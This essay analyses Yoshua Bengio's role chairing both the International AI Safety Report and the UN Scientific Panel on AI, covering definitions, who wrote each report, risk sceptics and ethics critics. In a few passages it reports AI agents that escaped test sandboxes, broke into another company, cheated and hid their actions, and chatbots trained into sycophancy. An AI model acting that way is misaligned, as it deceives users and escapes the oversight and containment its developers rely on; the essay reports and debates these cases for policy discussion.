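The panel also introduced the idea that AI systems "perceive, learn and act" and learn from "experience represented by data". Salvaggio objects that this makes a company's choice of training data sound like something that happened to the machine. He objects to similar wording elsewhere in the report, for example where the panel describes chatbots as having developed sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users. He replies that companies trained the chatbots in a way that strengthened this tendency, and that executives released them.

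The comparison supports part of his case. The panel's definition mentions people less than the others do, and it leaves out that people choose what an AI system is for. But the OECD dropped the word "human-defined" in its 2023 revision, more than two years before the panel had members. The newer language is also common in computer science. Tom Mitchell's 1997 textbook *Machine Learning* defined learning in terms of "experience" long before Bengio began warning about catastrophe. A panel with many computer scientists could have produced this definition under almost any chair.

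The report also doesn't hide human responsibility as thoroughly as Salvaggio's title suggests. In a section on the concentration of AI development, the panel writes that many decisions about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms". It also notes that the companies under evaluation largely design the safety tests, and that assurance of safety depends largely on their goodwill. Salvaggio approvingly quotes a line that identifies design and deployment decisions as the main drivers of harm. He argues that the definition and much of the wording undermine such passages, which is a fair criticism of the drafting but a much smaller one than saying the report erases human responsibility.

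Forty members agreed to the text, which is a reason, though not a decisive one, not to blame Bengio for it. Members could read and comment on any draft, and no public evidence shows that he wrote the definition. But Ressa said they wrote the report in about a month and a half, and the panel does not expect any member to endorse every point. Under those conditions, the members may have let the definition through without much thought.

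Bengio's own statements also fit the theory poorly. At the July launch, he said that AI "is developed by humans under societal rules and incentives". In September he said that the race between companies resulted from their own choices. Yet he began the same speech by describing AI agents that escaped, cheated and hid what they had done, the kind of language Salvaggio dislikes. Bengio evidently sees no conflict between describing machines as actors and holding companies responsible for them.

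### The case for an outspoken chair

A famous chair can attract people who would refuse a less prominent one. The senior advisers to the 2025 edition included Geoffrey Hinton, who shares Bengio's fears, and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who is better known for doubting that AI will soon transform the economy. Both won Nobel Prizes in 2024. No one can tell how many contributors joined because of Bengio and how many joined because some 30 governments backed the report.

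A better argument is that readers can allow for a view they know about. Anyone can look up what Bengio thinks, whereas a chair who kept quiet might hold equally strong opinions and escape scrutiny. This argument works well for the o3 note, which has his name on it, but less well for scope and the choice of writers, because readers cannot see what a different chair would have chosen and so don't know how much to allow for his views. Public advocacy may also reduce trust in a report even if readers make the right allowance, which researchers have studied in experiments.

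Defenders can add that anyone who knows enough to chair an assessment of AI risk will have an opinion about it. That is true, and having an opinion is a poor reason to pass someone over for a chair who has never thought about the subject. But campaigning for an opinion and founding an organisation to act on it go further than holding one. Governments could find eminent computer scientists who have done neither, although those scientists might be less willing to give up the time.

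The disclaimers are the weakest defence of the report's neutrality. The 2025 edition says it does not represent the views of the Chair, but the same statement gives the Chair ultimate responsibility for the report. A few pages later, Bengio gives his views in a first-person note. The disclaimer protects him and his colleagues from having to defend every sentence, which is useful in a document by 96 people, but it is not evidence that he had no influence on the content.

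### One chair for two assessments

When two independent groups of scientists reach similar conclusions, each makes the other more believable. Bengio heads both assessments, which weakens that effect because a sceptic can attribute any agreement to him. Judging by the membership lists, this would usually be unfair. Apart from Bengio, only four of the UN panel's members also contributed to the January 2025 edition: Hoda Heidari, Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf. The other 35 looked at the evidence without having worked on that edition, even if they relied on much of the same research.

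Bengio's double role also affects how the two series divide their work. The narrow 2026 edition leaves many topics to bodies such as the UN panel, which he now helps to lead. He can't have planned this, since the edition came out nine days before the General Assembly appointed him. Having him in both places should make it easier to avoid duplication, but if he misjudges which risks deserve attention, the mistake could affect both series.

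Ressa balances Bengio in several ways. She comes from a developing country and a different profession, and at the launch she gave prominence to her main subject, how false information damages democracy. On 21 September 2026, the day the panel published its brief on loss of control, she also complained that the debate treats AI risk either as existential, with "killer robots" on the way, or as unimportant, according to AFP's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026). Joëlle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, said at the same event that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Bengio did not disagree, but he wanted people to distinguish what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate, and warned that shouting loudly invites others to shout back.

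But Ressa shares Bengio's view that the danger is serious. The rule that paired them concerns their countries and does not require them to hold different opinions. In the July press release she called the risks "to our species" too high, and both signed a declaration published by The Elders, a group of former political leaders. They also issued a joint message alongside the preliminary report, separate from the text the panel had agreed. In it they warned that competition was leading the world into risks "whose magnitude is grossly underestimated", as Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance, Investment* reported. That is much stronger than the executive summary, in which the panel promises an analysis without undue optimism or pessimism. Ressa tends to defer to Bengio on technical questions, as she did several times at the launch, so she is not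 well placed to challenge him on how likely a loss of control is.

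## Who the writers are and which disciplines they come from

Bengio's team recruits the International AI Safety Report's writers, while the UN filled its Scientific Panel through a worldwide competition and a vote by governments. By 2026, more than half of the report's writers were social scientists or policy researchers, but four in five members of the UN panel were computer scientists.

### Recruiting writers for the International AI Safety Report

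When it commissioned the report in November 2023, the UK government promised that Bengio would have the support of "a diverse group of leading AI academics". The rules that followed in February 2024 were looser, calling only for writers "from a range of backgrounds and areas of expertise".

An early advertisement, Mila's *Call for applications*, offered one to two weeks of full-time paid work in March 2024, with credit as a co-author. Each recruit would draft one or more sections of one to ten pages, revise them after comments, and check them again after "central writers" had edited them. Applicants had to be close to finishing a PhD or have equivalent experience. They also had to belong to a leading academic programme or an AI civil society organisation. Employees of commercial companies could not apply.

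A doctoral student could therefore write part of the report, which makes sense because the job consists of reading many papers quickly. Most of the eminent academics became senior advisers, so the phrase "leading AI academics" doesn't describe all the writers.

In its call for writers, Mila asked for expertise in one of four areas: misuse of AI, systemic risks such as unemployment and "ceding control", tests of what frontier models can do, and risk management. Bias, privacy, copyright and the environment were not on the list, though the interim edition had a section on each. The team may already have had writers for those sections. It is unclear how many people applied, or how many of the writers came through the call rather than by invitation.

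### Filling the 40 UN seats

The UN's open call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025, and about one applicant in 65 got a seat. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the candidates, according to the United Nations. The General Assembly approved 40 members, who will serve until 11 February 2029.

The United Nations put expertise in AI or a related field first among its criteria, ahead of balance across disciplines, regions and sexes. It also gave "due consideration" to government nominees.

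The Inquirer reported that the United States voted against the list partly because it objected to "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members. The complaint has some merit. The criteria are public, but they don't explain how the reviewers got from more than 2,600 names to 40, or how much a government's nomination helped. Still, outsiders know more about this selection than about how Bengio's team chose its writers.

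### Counting the writers

The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* credits 96 experts, but only 30 of them wrote the text or led the writing. The others are the Chair, 33 nominees of governments and international organisations, and 32 senior advisers. The counts below cover only those 30 and their equivalents in the other editions, 17 people in the 2024 interim edition and 33 in the 2026 edition. The counts exclude Bengio, except as a member of the UN panel.

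This report classifies each person by one discipline and one type of institution. The discipline is the main field of the person's published work or, if they have changed fields, the field of their recent work on AI. The institution is where they hold the first current post given in the contributor list or their official biography. Beliefs about AI risk do not affect the classification. "Security" covers computer security and biosecurity, and psychology counts as a social science.

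| | 2024 interim | 2025 | 2026 | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Discipline** | | | | |
| Computer science and engineering | 10 | 14 | 9 | 32 |
| Social science and policy research | 5 | 13 | 19 | 1 |
| Philosophy | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Law | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Security | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Other | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| **Institution** | | | | |
| University or research institute | 11 | 20 | 18 | 30 |
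| AI safety or governance organisation | 4 | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| Other nonprofit or think tank | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Company | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Government agency | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Independent or no employer listed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **17** | **30** | **33** | **40** |

Institutions are fairly easy to code because the contributor lists include them, but the lists don't give anyone's discipline, and many people who work on AI policy have no single one. For example, Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, publishes estimates of how fast computing power and algorithms are improving. His subject is machine learning, but his methods are closer to an economist's, so this report counts him as a social scientist, along with his former Epoch colleague Tamay Besiroglu. Moving both to computer science would raise that field's 2025 count from 14 to 16.

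Nicole Wheeler is hard to classify for a different reason. She is a computational biologist who works on preventing the misuse of biology, which puts her under security, but she could equally count as a natural scientist. The 2025 list has her at the University of Birmingham and the 2026 list at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funding body. Her post there is the only government one in the table, though her subject has not changed.

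Computer scientists fell from well over half of the writers in 2024 to just over a quarter in 2026, and social scientists and policy researchers took their place. Another coder could easily classify three or four people in each edition differently, but that would not reverse the trend. The social scientists and policy researchers are more often people who work on AI governance full time, at a university centre or a specialist organisation, than sociologists or anthropologists studying how AI affects a community.

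The share of writers from AI safety and governance organisations, mostly nonprofits, also grew, from under a quarter in 2024 and 2025 to nearly a third in 2026. That year they included Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour such as deception, and Forethought, which supplied two writers and studies how society might handle a transition to very advanced AI. These organisations employ many of the people who know the research on frontier risks best. But their founders and funders set them up because they thought those risks important, so their staff are not a random sample of experts.

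No edition has had a writer whose main field is law. The lawyers, including Lee Tiedrich of Duke University and Vidushi Marda of AI Collaborative, are senior advisers. By the same coding rule, 17 of the 24 senior advisers in 2026 are computer scientists or engineers, and more computer scientists now comment on the text than write it.

### Where they work

Nearly all of the International AI Safety Report's writers come from institutions in North America and Europe. The only exceptions in 2024 and 2025 were Leila Khalatbari of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI in Beijing. Ng was the only clear exception in 2026. No writer in any edition had a post at an institution in Africa, Latin America or India.

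British institutions supplied one writer in 2024, five in 2025 and 11 in 2026, the same number as American institutions that year. Britain pays for the report, but its unusually large number of AI governance organisations probably explains more of the increase than any preference for British writers.

The senior advisers come from a slightly wider range of countries, including Brazil, Chile and China. Most of the geographical diversity comes from the Expert Advisory Panel, to which 29 countries sent nominees in 2026, as Bengio and colleagues report. Kenya and Indonesia, for example, have nominees who can comment on the draft, but none of its writers are from universities in Nairobi or Jakarta.

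The UN panel is much broader. By nationality, it has 15 members from the UN's group of Western European and other states (which includes Canada, Australia and, in this count, the United States), ten from Asia and the Pacific, eight from Africa, four from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three from Eastern Europe. Nationality overstates the difference somewhat, because many members have built careers abroad. The United Nations' *Panel Members*, its page of official biographies, lists the members from Senegal, Iran, and Saint Kitts and Nevis as teaching at American universities, the Nigerian member at a Canadian one, and the Egyptian member in Zurich. At least seven members work at American institutions, although only two are listed as American.

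Even so, the panel has had members based in Kampala, Pretoria, Recife and Chennai from the start. They may notice gaps in the evidence that a group based in Oxford and Boston would miss, such as how badly AI systems perform in languages with little training data.

### Who left and who joined

Thirteen of the 28 members of the 2025 writing group also wrote for the 2026 edition. Twelve are in the writing group again, and the thirteenth, Philip Fox of the KIRA Center, is now a core writer, one of the more senior roles Bengio and colleagues introduced for 2026. The other 20 of the 2026 edition's 33 writers are new.

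All 15 people who wrote for the interim edition under its lead writer and scientific lead also wrote for the 2025 edition, where 13 others joined them. Only four of the original 15 (Rishi Bommasani, Stephen Casper, Vasilios Mavroudis and Ng) stayed for the 2026 edition, along with nine of the 13 who had joined for 2025.

Sören Mindermann and Daniel Privitera, who led the first two editions, moved into advisory roles for the 2026 edition. Neither its two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, nor its three chapter leads were among the 2025 contributors. This turnover is some reassurance to anyone who fears that the same team writes every edition, though the Chair, who appoints the team, has not changed.

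Ten of the 15 writers who left are computer scientists, compared with six of the 20 who joined. Several of the departures match the narrower scope of the 2026 edition. Emma Strubell is known for research on the energy that language models use, Shayne Longpre for work on where training data comes from and who may use it, and Chinasa Okolo for work on AI in developing countries. The 2026 edition dropped the chapters on all three subjects. Hoda Heidari, now on the UN panel, also left.

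Many of the newcomers have expertise that fits the remaining chapters. Richard Moulange works on biosecurity, and Cameron Jones has run experiments on whether people can tell chatbots from humans. Prunkl, a philosopher, has written about AI and human autonomy, which has its own chapter in 2026. David Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas have written together about how people might gradually lose influence over a society run by AI. The choice of topics affects who is needed to write the report. Once the environment was dropped, for example, there was less need for an expert on it, so the turnover does not show that Bengio removed people whose opinions he disliked.

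Ben Garfinkel, Theodora Skeadas and Tobin South left the writing team but informally reviewed the 2026 edition.

The advisers have changed far less than the writers. Fewer than half of the writers stayed, and they have more influence over the wording than anyone except the Chair. Of the 32 senior advisers in 2025, 23 returned in 2026, and only one new adviser joined them, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer. On the Expert Advisory Panel, 25 of the 33 nominees named in January 2025 were still there a year later.

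### The UN panel's computer scientists

Some of the UN panel's 32 computer scientists and engineers, including Bengio and Bernhard Schölkopf, work on the methods behind modern AI. Others study how people use computers, apply AI to health or farming, or build language models for neglected languages. Four of the official biographies mention "responsible AI". The other eight members are a philosopher, a lawyer, a social scientist who studies children's lives online, two physicists, a physician, a coastal scientist and Ressa, a journalist.

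This is a narrow range of disciplines for a panel that must assess AI's effects on economies, human rights and democracy. No member is a practising academic economist, although Leslie Teo of AI Singapore was chief economist at GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, before he began building language models. A reader who wants to know whether AI will push down wages could reasonably prefer an assessment by people who study wages, though computer scientists can read the economics literature and the panel may consult outside experts.

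Judging by published work, Bengio is the only member who has made catastrophic risk his main subject. Others work on closely related subjects. Maximilian Nickel leads alignment research at Meta, and Qinghua Lu of CSIRO in Australia works on engineering methods for safe AI. If the panel warns about catastrophe, it is therefore hard to attribute the warning to a majority of specialists in catastrophe. But most members are also not specialists in the evidence for the panel's most dramatic claims, and they may have had to rely on a few colleagues who are.

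Seven members of the UN panel work mainly for companies, including Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. Andrei Neznamov, a managing director at the Russian bank Sberbank, would be the eighth, but he is counted under the research institute that his biography lists first. The International AI Safety Report has had no company employees among its writers, and the UN panel has no one whose main post is at an AI safety or governance organisation. (Bengio is counted under his university, which his biography lists before LawZero.) The two groups therefore differ in where their members work, and few people belong to both.

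### People in both assessments

Bengio and the four other UN panel members who have worked on the International AI Safety Report had very different roles there.

| Person | International AI Safety Report | UN Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Chair, all editions | Co-chair |
| Hoda Heidari | Writer, 2024 and 2025 | Member |
| Teresa Ludermir | Senior adviser, all editions | Member |
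| Bernhard Schölkopf | Senior adviser, 2025 and 2026 | Member |
| Balaraman Ravindran | India's nominee on the Expert Advisory Panel, all editions | Member |
| Amandeep Gill | UN nominee on the Expert Advisory Panel, all editions | Coordinator of the Secretariat |

Heidari is no longer in the writing group, so Bengio is the only member of the UN panel with any control over the wording of the other report. The other three can only comment on it.

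Besides Gill's two roles in the table, his office was one of the three bodies that reviewed the candidates for the UN panel. None of this shows that he favoured anybody, and the UN panel's members elected Bengio themselves. But someone who already suspects that a small circle runs both assessments would find Gill's three roles stronger evidence than the overlap in membership.

Other connections are looser. Liming Zhu, Australia's nominee for the 2026 edition, is a research director at CSIRO, as is Lu. Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft commented on drafts of the International AI Safety Report, and each has an employee on the UN panel.

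### What agreement between them is worth

Shared members make agreement between two assessments less convincing, because the same person can bring the same mistake to both. Suppose, for illustration, that a panel has an 80% chance of calling a risk serious if it is, and a 30% chance if it is not. A reader who starts at 50% should move to about 73% after one panel calls the risk serious, and to about 88% if a completely separate panel agrees. But if there is an even chance that the second panel follows the first instead of judging for itself, the reader should only reach about 79%. If the second panel always follows the first, the reader should stay at 73%.

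Nobody knows where the two real assessments fall on this scale. Five people out of 40 is a small overlap, though one of the five leads both bodies. The sources the reports share probably matter more than the members they share. The United Nations report cites work by Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor and Elizabeth Seger, who all wrote for the other report's 2026 edition, and by Susan Leavy, one of that report's senior advisers. Two reviews of the same field should cite many of the same studies, but if an influential study is wrong, both may repeat the error even if they have no members in common.

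The UN panel is made up mostly of computer scientists, comes from every region and includes company researchers, so it has different habits and blind spots from the other report's team of Western policy researchers and computer scientists. If both find that tests of AI systems have become less reliable, their agreement is stronger evidence than the overlap in people would suggest. This is less true of findings on loss of control, because the UN panel has few specialists in that subject and the best known of them chairs the other report.

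### What the counts leave out

A contributor list doesn't show who drafted which sentence, or distinguish someone who wrote a few pages in two weeks from someone who worked on the whole text for months. The 2026 edition does separate its writers by rank. Of the nine people above the ordinary writing group, five are social scientists or policy researchers, three are computer scientists or engineers, and one, Prunkl, is a philosopher, which is close to the mix of the whole team. But the list doesn't match writers to chapters, so a reader can't tell whether the passage on loss of control came from someone at Apollo Research or from a labour economist.

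The printed roles are not always a reliable guide to who did what, either. Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, said that Leavy joined the core writing group for the full edition, but the 2025 list has her as a senior adviser. He may have misremembered, or she may have drafted text without being listed as a writer.

The UN panel reveals less about who wrote what, because all 40 members are authors of the whole report. They worked in seven groups, but the report does not list who was in which. The report also names three people from the United Nations University who helped with editing and drafting, and nine rapporteurs from five UN bodies, including UNESCO and the UN human rights office. The counts above exclude these 12 people, though some of them may have written more of the report than some members did.

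The counts also don't show disagreements within a discipline. Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, for example, are both computer scientists and senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report, but they disagree sharply about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe.

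## Where risk sceptics stand

At least three well-known risk sceptics have worked on the International AI Safety Report: Narayanan, his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor, and Gaël Varoquaux, a machine-learning researcher at the French institute Inria. They think speculation about catastrophe gets too much weight, but they take many of AI's risks seriously. Yann LeCun, the best-known scientist who rejects catastrophic risk outright, has no listed role.

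### LeCun's case against catastrophe

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton. He was Meta's chief AI scientist before he founded AMI Labs, which is developing an alternative to today's language models. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), a Fortune interview after the Hugging Face incident, LeCun blamed the companies for "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the sealed environments that are supposed to contain AI agents during tests. He said the agents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do".

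An insecure sandbox explains how the agents got out, but not why they then broke into another company. LeCun says they were carrying out their task, but much of the UN panel's concern is about agents that will break in to finish a task.

He also thinks the technology has limits. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that at the 2026 VivaTech fair in Paris he called language models useful, and even superhuman at translation and some coding, but not a path to human-level intelligence. In Seoul on 12 October, he said that today's AI is not smart enough to control humanity and that, outside mathematics and software, it mostly replays what people already know. *Yann LeCun: "AI Rule Over Humanity Is Science Fiction"* (Park, 2026), a Korean news article, also reports his claim that AI improves gradually in many fields, so no superhuman system could suddenly appear and take over.

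The exception for mathematics and software is large, because an AI needs software skills for cyberattacks and for much of AI research. LeCun is also trying to remove the limits he describes. AMI Labs aims to build systems that understand the physical world and can predict what happens next. If it succeeds, the weaknesses of language models will no longer be a reason for reassurance, and his case will depend on gradual progress and good engineering.

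LeCun also thinks the warnings do damage. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he called extinction fears "extremely destructive" and said they were making some teenagers depressed. At VivaTech he compared limits on open models, which anyone can download, to the Catholic Church's and the Ottoman Empire's resistance to the printing press. Someone who thinks warnings do damage could object to an official report on catastrophic risk even if it were accurate.

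### Narayanan and Kapoor's slow transformation

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. They expect AI to transform society but reject the view of it as a separate species that may become superintelligent.

Narayanan updated the argument in July 2026 in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul. He divides AI's economic effects into four stages: researchers improve the models, companies turn them into products, early users experiment, and then whole organisations rearrange their work. He argues that the last stage takes decades and has hardly begun. When factories first got electricity, owners swapped their steam engines for electric generators and gained little. It took 40 years to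 work out that electricity allowed a different layout, built around the assembly line.

Narayanan's newer evidence concerns reliability. An agent that scores 70% on a test may solve the same 70% of tasks every time, or it may fail unpredictably on any task. A business can use the first agent for the tasks it solves but can't do much with the second. His team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

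He says the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as AI systems that build their own better successors. Even then, he doubts that superintelligence would follow automatically or that it would quickly cure diseases, since clinical trials can take 10 to 15 years no matter how intelligent the drug's inventor is. His supporting claim in July that language models seemed "nowhere close" to the great leaps of human scientific creativity, with possible exceptions in narrow domains, dated quickly. Three months later, even LeCun was exempting all of mathematics from AI's limits. The reliability result does not depend on that claim.

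*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) concedes that slow adoption offers little protection against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for a company to reorganise. The paper accepts that AI could help people carry out cyberattacks and biological attacks, and disagrees mainly about the remedy. It argues that restricting the most capable models would delay attackers by a few months at most, because open models are only that far behind. It favours investing in resilience instead, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and testing the defences of hospitals and power grids.

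In the keynote, Narayanan said, "We're not AI skeptics", which fairly describes his view of the technology. But he and Kapoor doubt the evidence for catastrophe. In a July 2024 essay, they argued that estimates of the probability of extinction are too unreliable to inform policy.

### Varoquaux's doubts about scale

Varoquaux objects to the belief that AI improves mainly because companies build bigger models. He criticised it in a 2024 paper with Sasha Luccioni and Meredith Whittaker, and again in *AI*, the slides for a January 2025 talk. He argues that this belief plays down advances in how researchers design and train models. He also argues that it is politically harmful, because a single training run has become so expensive that large companies set the agenda and open-source developers no longer can. He also called the investment boom a bubble.

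Bengio and colleagues partly support his argument. They found that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, but also that larger training runs were still helping and capabilities were still rising. His argument is therefore a better objection to the industry's strategy than to warnings about catastrophe. If clever methods matter more than size, dangerous capabilities could become cheaper and spread to more people.

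His own list of risks, headed "Beyond fantasms", includes discrimination, privacy, biosecurity and the concentration of power. The last item, "critical emergent behavior", is the closest to loss of control. On these slides, he has as much in common with fairness-focused scholars as with LeCun.

### What the three could change

Narayanan and Varoquaux have been senior advisers since the interim edition. Kapoor joined the writing group for the 2025 edition and stayed for 2026. As a writer, he can choose which studies a passage describes and how. The advisers comment on a consolidated draft, after the writers have made most of those choices. None of the three can veto a passage, and the published rules gave only government and international nominees a way to record a dissent. But given the report's disclaimer, nobody should read their names as an endorsement.

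The best evidence that a sceptic shaped the text comes from *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* (Ali, 2025). Kapoor led the 2025 edition's section on open models, a topic the team had added since the interim edition. He argued there that readers should judge these models by their marginal risk, meaning the danger they add beyond that of existing technology. His example was a 2023 exercise in which MIT students showed that a language model could help someone make a biological weapon. Kapoor said all the information involved was also on Wikipedia.

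He had support on the team. In February 2024 he had written about the societal impact of open models with Narayanan, Rishi Bommasani, Percy Liang and Daniel Ho. All of them except Ho contributed to the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, Bommasani as a writer and Liang as a senior adviser.

The idea of marginal risk has held up better than the Wikipedia example. Sceptics ask how much risk AI adds, and the answer can still be alarming. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

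The 2026 edition moved open models from the chapter on risks to the chapter on managing risks. It also added a section on building societal resilience, the remedy that Kapoor and Narayanan prefer. They would probably welcome both changes, but there is no public evidence that either man caused them.

Kapoor told Ali that the report was valuable because it showed a consensus among experts with "wildly different opinions", and that it helped to set out where they disagreed. Varoquaux presented the interim report's main messages in his January 2025 talk, alongside his personal views. Neither he nor Narayanan appears to have said publicly whether his comments changed the text.

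### Why LeCun is missing

There appears to be no public record of Bengio's team inviting LeCun, or of LeCun declining. He may have been ineligible, since Bengio kept company staff out of the interim edition. The same practice apparently applied to senior advisers for the 2025 edition, because it notes that one of them, Pascale Fung, advised on it before she joined Meta. LeCun worked at Meta the whole time the first two editions were being written, so this practice would have excluded him whatever he thought about extinction risk.

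He could have commented through his employer, since Meta reviewed drafts of both full editions. The acknowledgements list the companies but not the employees who read the drafts.

LeCun has been willing to do some official work. According to Varoquaux's slides, LeCun and Varoquaux both sat on France's AI commission, whose 15 members included eight technology executives. Joëlle Barral, who is now on the UN Scientific Panel, was on the commission too. The UN panel also accepts company employees, but it is unknown whether LeCun was among its 2,600 applicants.

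Kapoor, Narayanan and Varoquaux can't make up for LeCun's absence. They can press for better evidence, but none of them shares his view that AI takeover is science fiction. The writers can describe that view without him, but as its best-known defender he would be more likely to notice if they described it badly. When the 2026 edition came out, Bengio told Transformer that "we can't be in total denial about those risks", because evidence for them had begun to appear. He was replying to people like LeCun, since the sceptics on his own team were not in denial.

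### Do worried people choose themselves?

LeCun told Forlini that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push". He meant effective altruism, a philosophical movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI. The charge can be true without anyone acting in bad faith, because people who think a catastrophe is likely have more reason to study it than people who think the idea is silly. When a government looks for authors who know the research, most of the candidates may therefore already be worried.

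The effect can be large. In a hypothetical group of 100 AI researchers, 20 fear a catastrophe. If ten of those 20 go on to specialise in catastrophic risk, and only four of the other 80 do, then ten of the 14 specialists (about 71%) will be worried, compared with 20% of the whole group.

The usual reply is that experts take a hazard seriously because they understand it. Few people would discount a volcanologist's warning just because volcanologists find volcanoes interesting. In the example, the split would also be ten to four if the 14 specialists had started with typical opinions and seven more had become convinced through their research. An outsider could distinguish the two explanations only by learning what the specialists believed before they entered the field, and there seems to be no survey of those earlier beliefs.

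But volcanologists can learn from past eruptions, and everyone can see when they are wrong. Specialists in AI-assisted cyberattacks are in a similar position, but nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor distrust estimates of that risk. The reply is therefore strong for the chapters on misuse but weak for the most extreme claims about loss of control.

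The charge does not easily explain people who became worried late. Fear of extinction did not draw Bengio or Hinton into AI. They made their names in deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, long before they became known for their warnings. The Peak's *The Godfathers of AI can't agree on how dangerous it is*, from October 2023, describes Bengio as having long warned about misuse but only recently about something more apocalyptic. But LeCun, who has the same background and shared the Turing Award with both men, is not worried, so knowing how the technology works does not settle whether the fear is justified.

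Williams (2026) notes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that belief in imminent superintelligence is concentrated among people who work on AI or AI safety and in movements such as effective altruism, a pattern self-selection would produce. But he thinks it would be wrong to dismiss the idea, because AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records also take it seriously.

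Self-selection is probably real, and it matters most for loss of control, where outside checks are weakest. This is a reason to recruit writers who didn't come to AI through fear of catastrophe, such as Kapoor, whose research is on testing what AI agents can do. But ignoring the specialists would also select for a belief. Sceptics self-select too. LeCun's 2023 debate with Bengio began when LeCun asked experts who did not believe in extinction threats to speak up, and those who answered such a call would not have been a random sample.

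### Are the reports too mild?

People worried about catastrophe can make the opposite complaint, that a sentence both Hinton and Narayanan must accept may be weaker than the evidence justifies. Nobody seems to have made this case in detail against the International AI Safety Report, although Ressa came close when she called the UN report the floor of its members' concern. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio complained of extreme risks that "we are still not taking them seriously enough", but he was talking about society and its decision-makers.

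The complaint applies better to the UN panel, because its members work by consensus. Bengio's team does not have to agree, since the Chair can decide the wording. In the 2025 edition, the contributors say they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", and on loss of control they set out the competing opinions instead of a compromise.

A list of opinions can still make a warning sound milder. The 2026 executive summary says that by 2030 progress could plausibly slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. That is accurate, but a minister can't tell from it which outcome to plan for. Bengio's foreword says the team added scenarios and forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to make the range of outcomes more specific, which is a better solution than removing the sceptics.

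Some of the mildness also comes from publication delays, which sceptics did not cause. The 2026 edition said that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a human about half an hour, a figure that was badly out of date by the end of the year.

Working with sceptics can also produce firm statements. In September 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explained why it was hard to find a middle ground with AI 2027, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. Later that year the two camps wrote down what they did agree on. According to a summary of *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2025), they expected AI to do so well on existing tests by 2028 that the tests would stop being useful, but to remain too unreliable for settings that need high assurance until at least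 the end of 2029. They did not address their disagreement about the longer term. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, later reviewed the 2026 edition informally, so Bengio's team heard from both sides.

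## Where fairness-focused AI ethics scholars stand

Scholars who study discrimination, surveillance and other present harms of AI have written for every edition of the International AI Safety Report, and some are members of the UN Scientific Panel. But the 2026 edition of the report has no section on bias, privacy, copyright or the environment, and the UN panel's first report covers all four only briefly.

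### The distraction argument

The ethics camp mainly objects that work on catastrophic risk takes talent, money and attention away from people AI is already harming. Roytburg and Miller (2025) call this the distraction argument in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. As they summarise it, today's harms fall mainly on marginalised groups, and a preoccupation with unlikely disasters delays justice for those groups until the disasters are prevented.

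They cite Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on racial and gender bias in facial analysis, who made a similar case against effective altruism in Wired. They also cite a philosophical paper on popular arguments against existential risk, co-written by Carina Prunkl. She became a lead writer of the 2026 edition, so at least one of the people running it knew of the objection.

Nobody disputes that AI is harming people now. The weaker step in the argument is the assumption that money spent on catastrophic risks would otherwise help those people. If a donor who pays for research on AI and engineered pandemics decided that AI was no threat, they might fund vaccine research rather than audits of hiring software.

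The safety camp can also argue that both fields are tiny compared with the industry they study. According to the United Nations report, five large technology companies were making capital investments at a rate of about $650 billion a year in early 2026. The two camps probably have more to gain from changing how that industry behaves than from taking each other's grants.

Some remedies serve both fairness and safety. Roytburg and Miller point out that ethics scholars want transparency and safety researchers want interpretability, and that both are trying to make sense of systems nobody understands well. A laboratory with enough access to test whether a model gives advice on making weapons could also test it for racial bias. An AI disaster would also harm the people the ethics camp wants to protect. The UN panel considers the global South disproportionately vulnerable to misuse of AI because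 countries there have less capacity to withstand it.

Many safety researchers argue that society can correct discrimination later but cannot undo extinction. An ethics scholar can reply that a wrongful deportation or a death is irreversible for the person it happens to, and that marginalised groups have been told before that their problems would be dealt with later.

The safety camp's answers work better for society as a whole than for an official report. A report has limited pages and writers, and ministers will read only so much of it. Whoever sets its scope has to leave something out, so the two camps do compete there.

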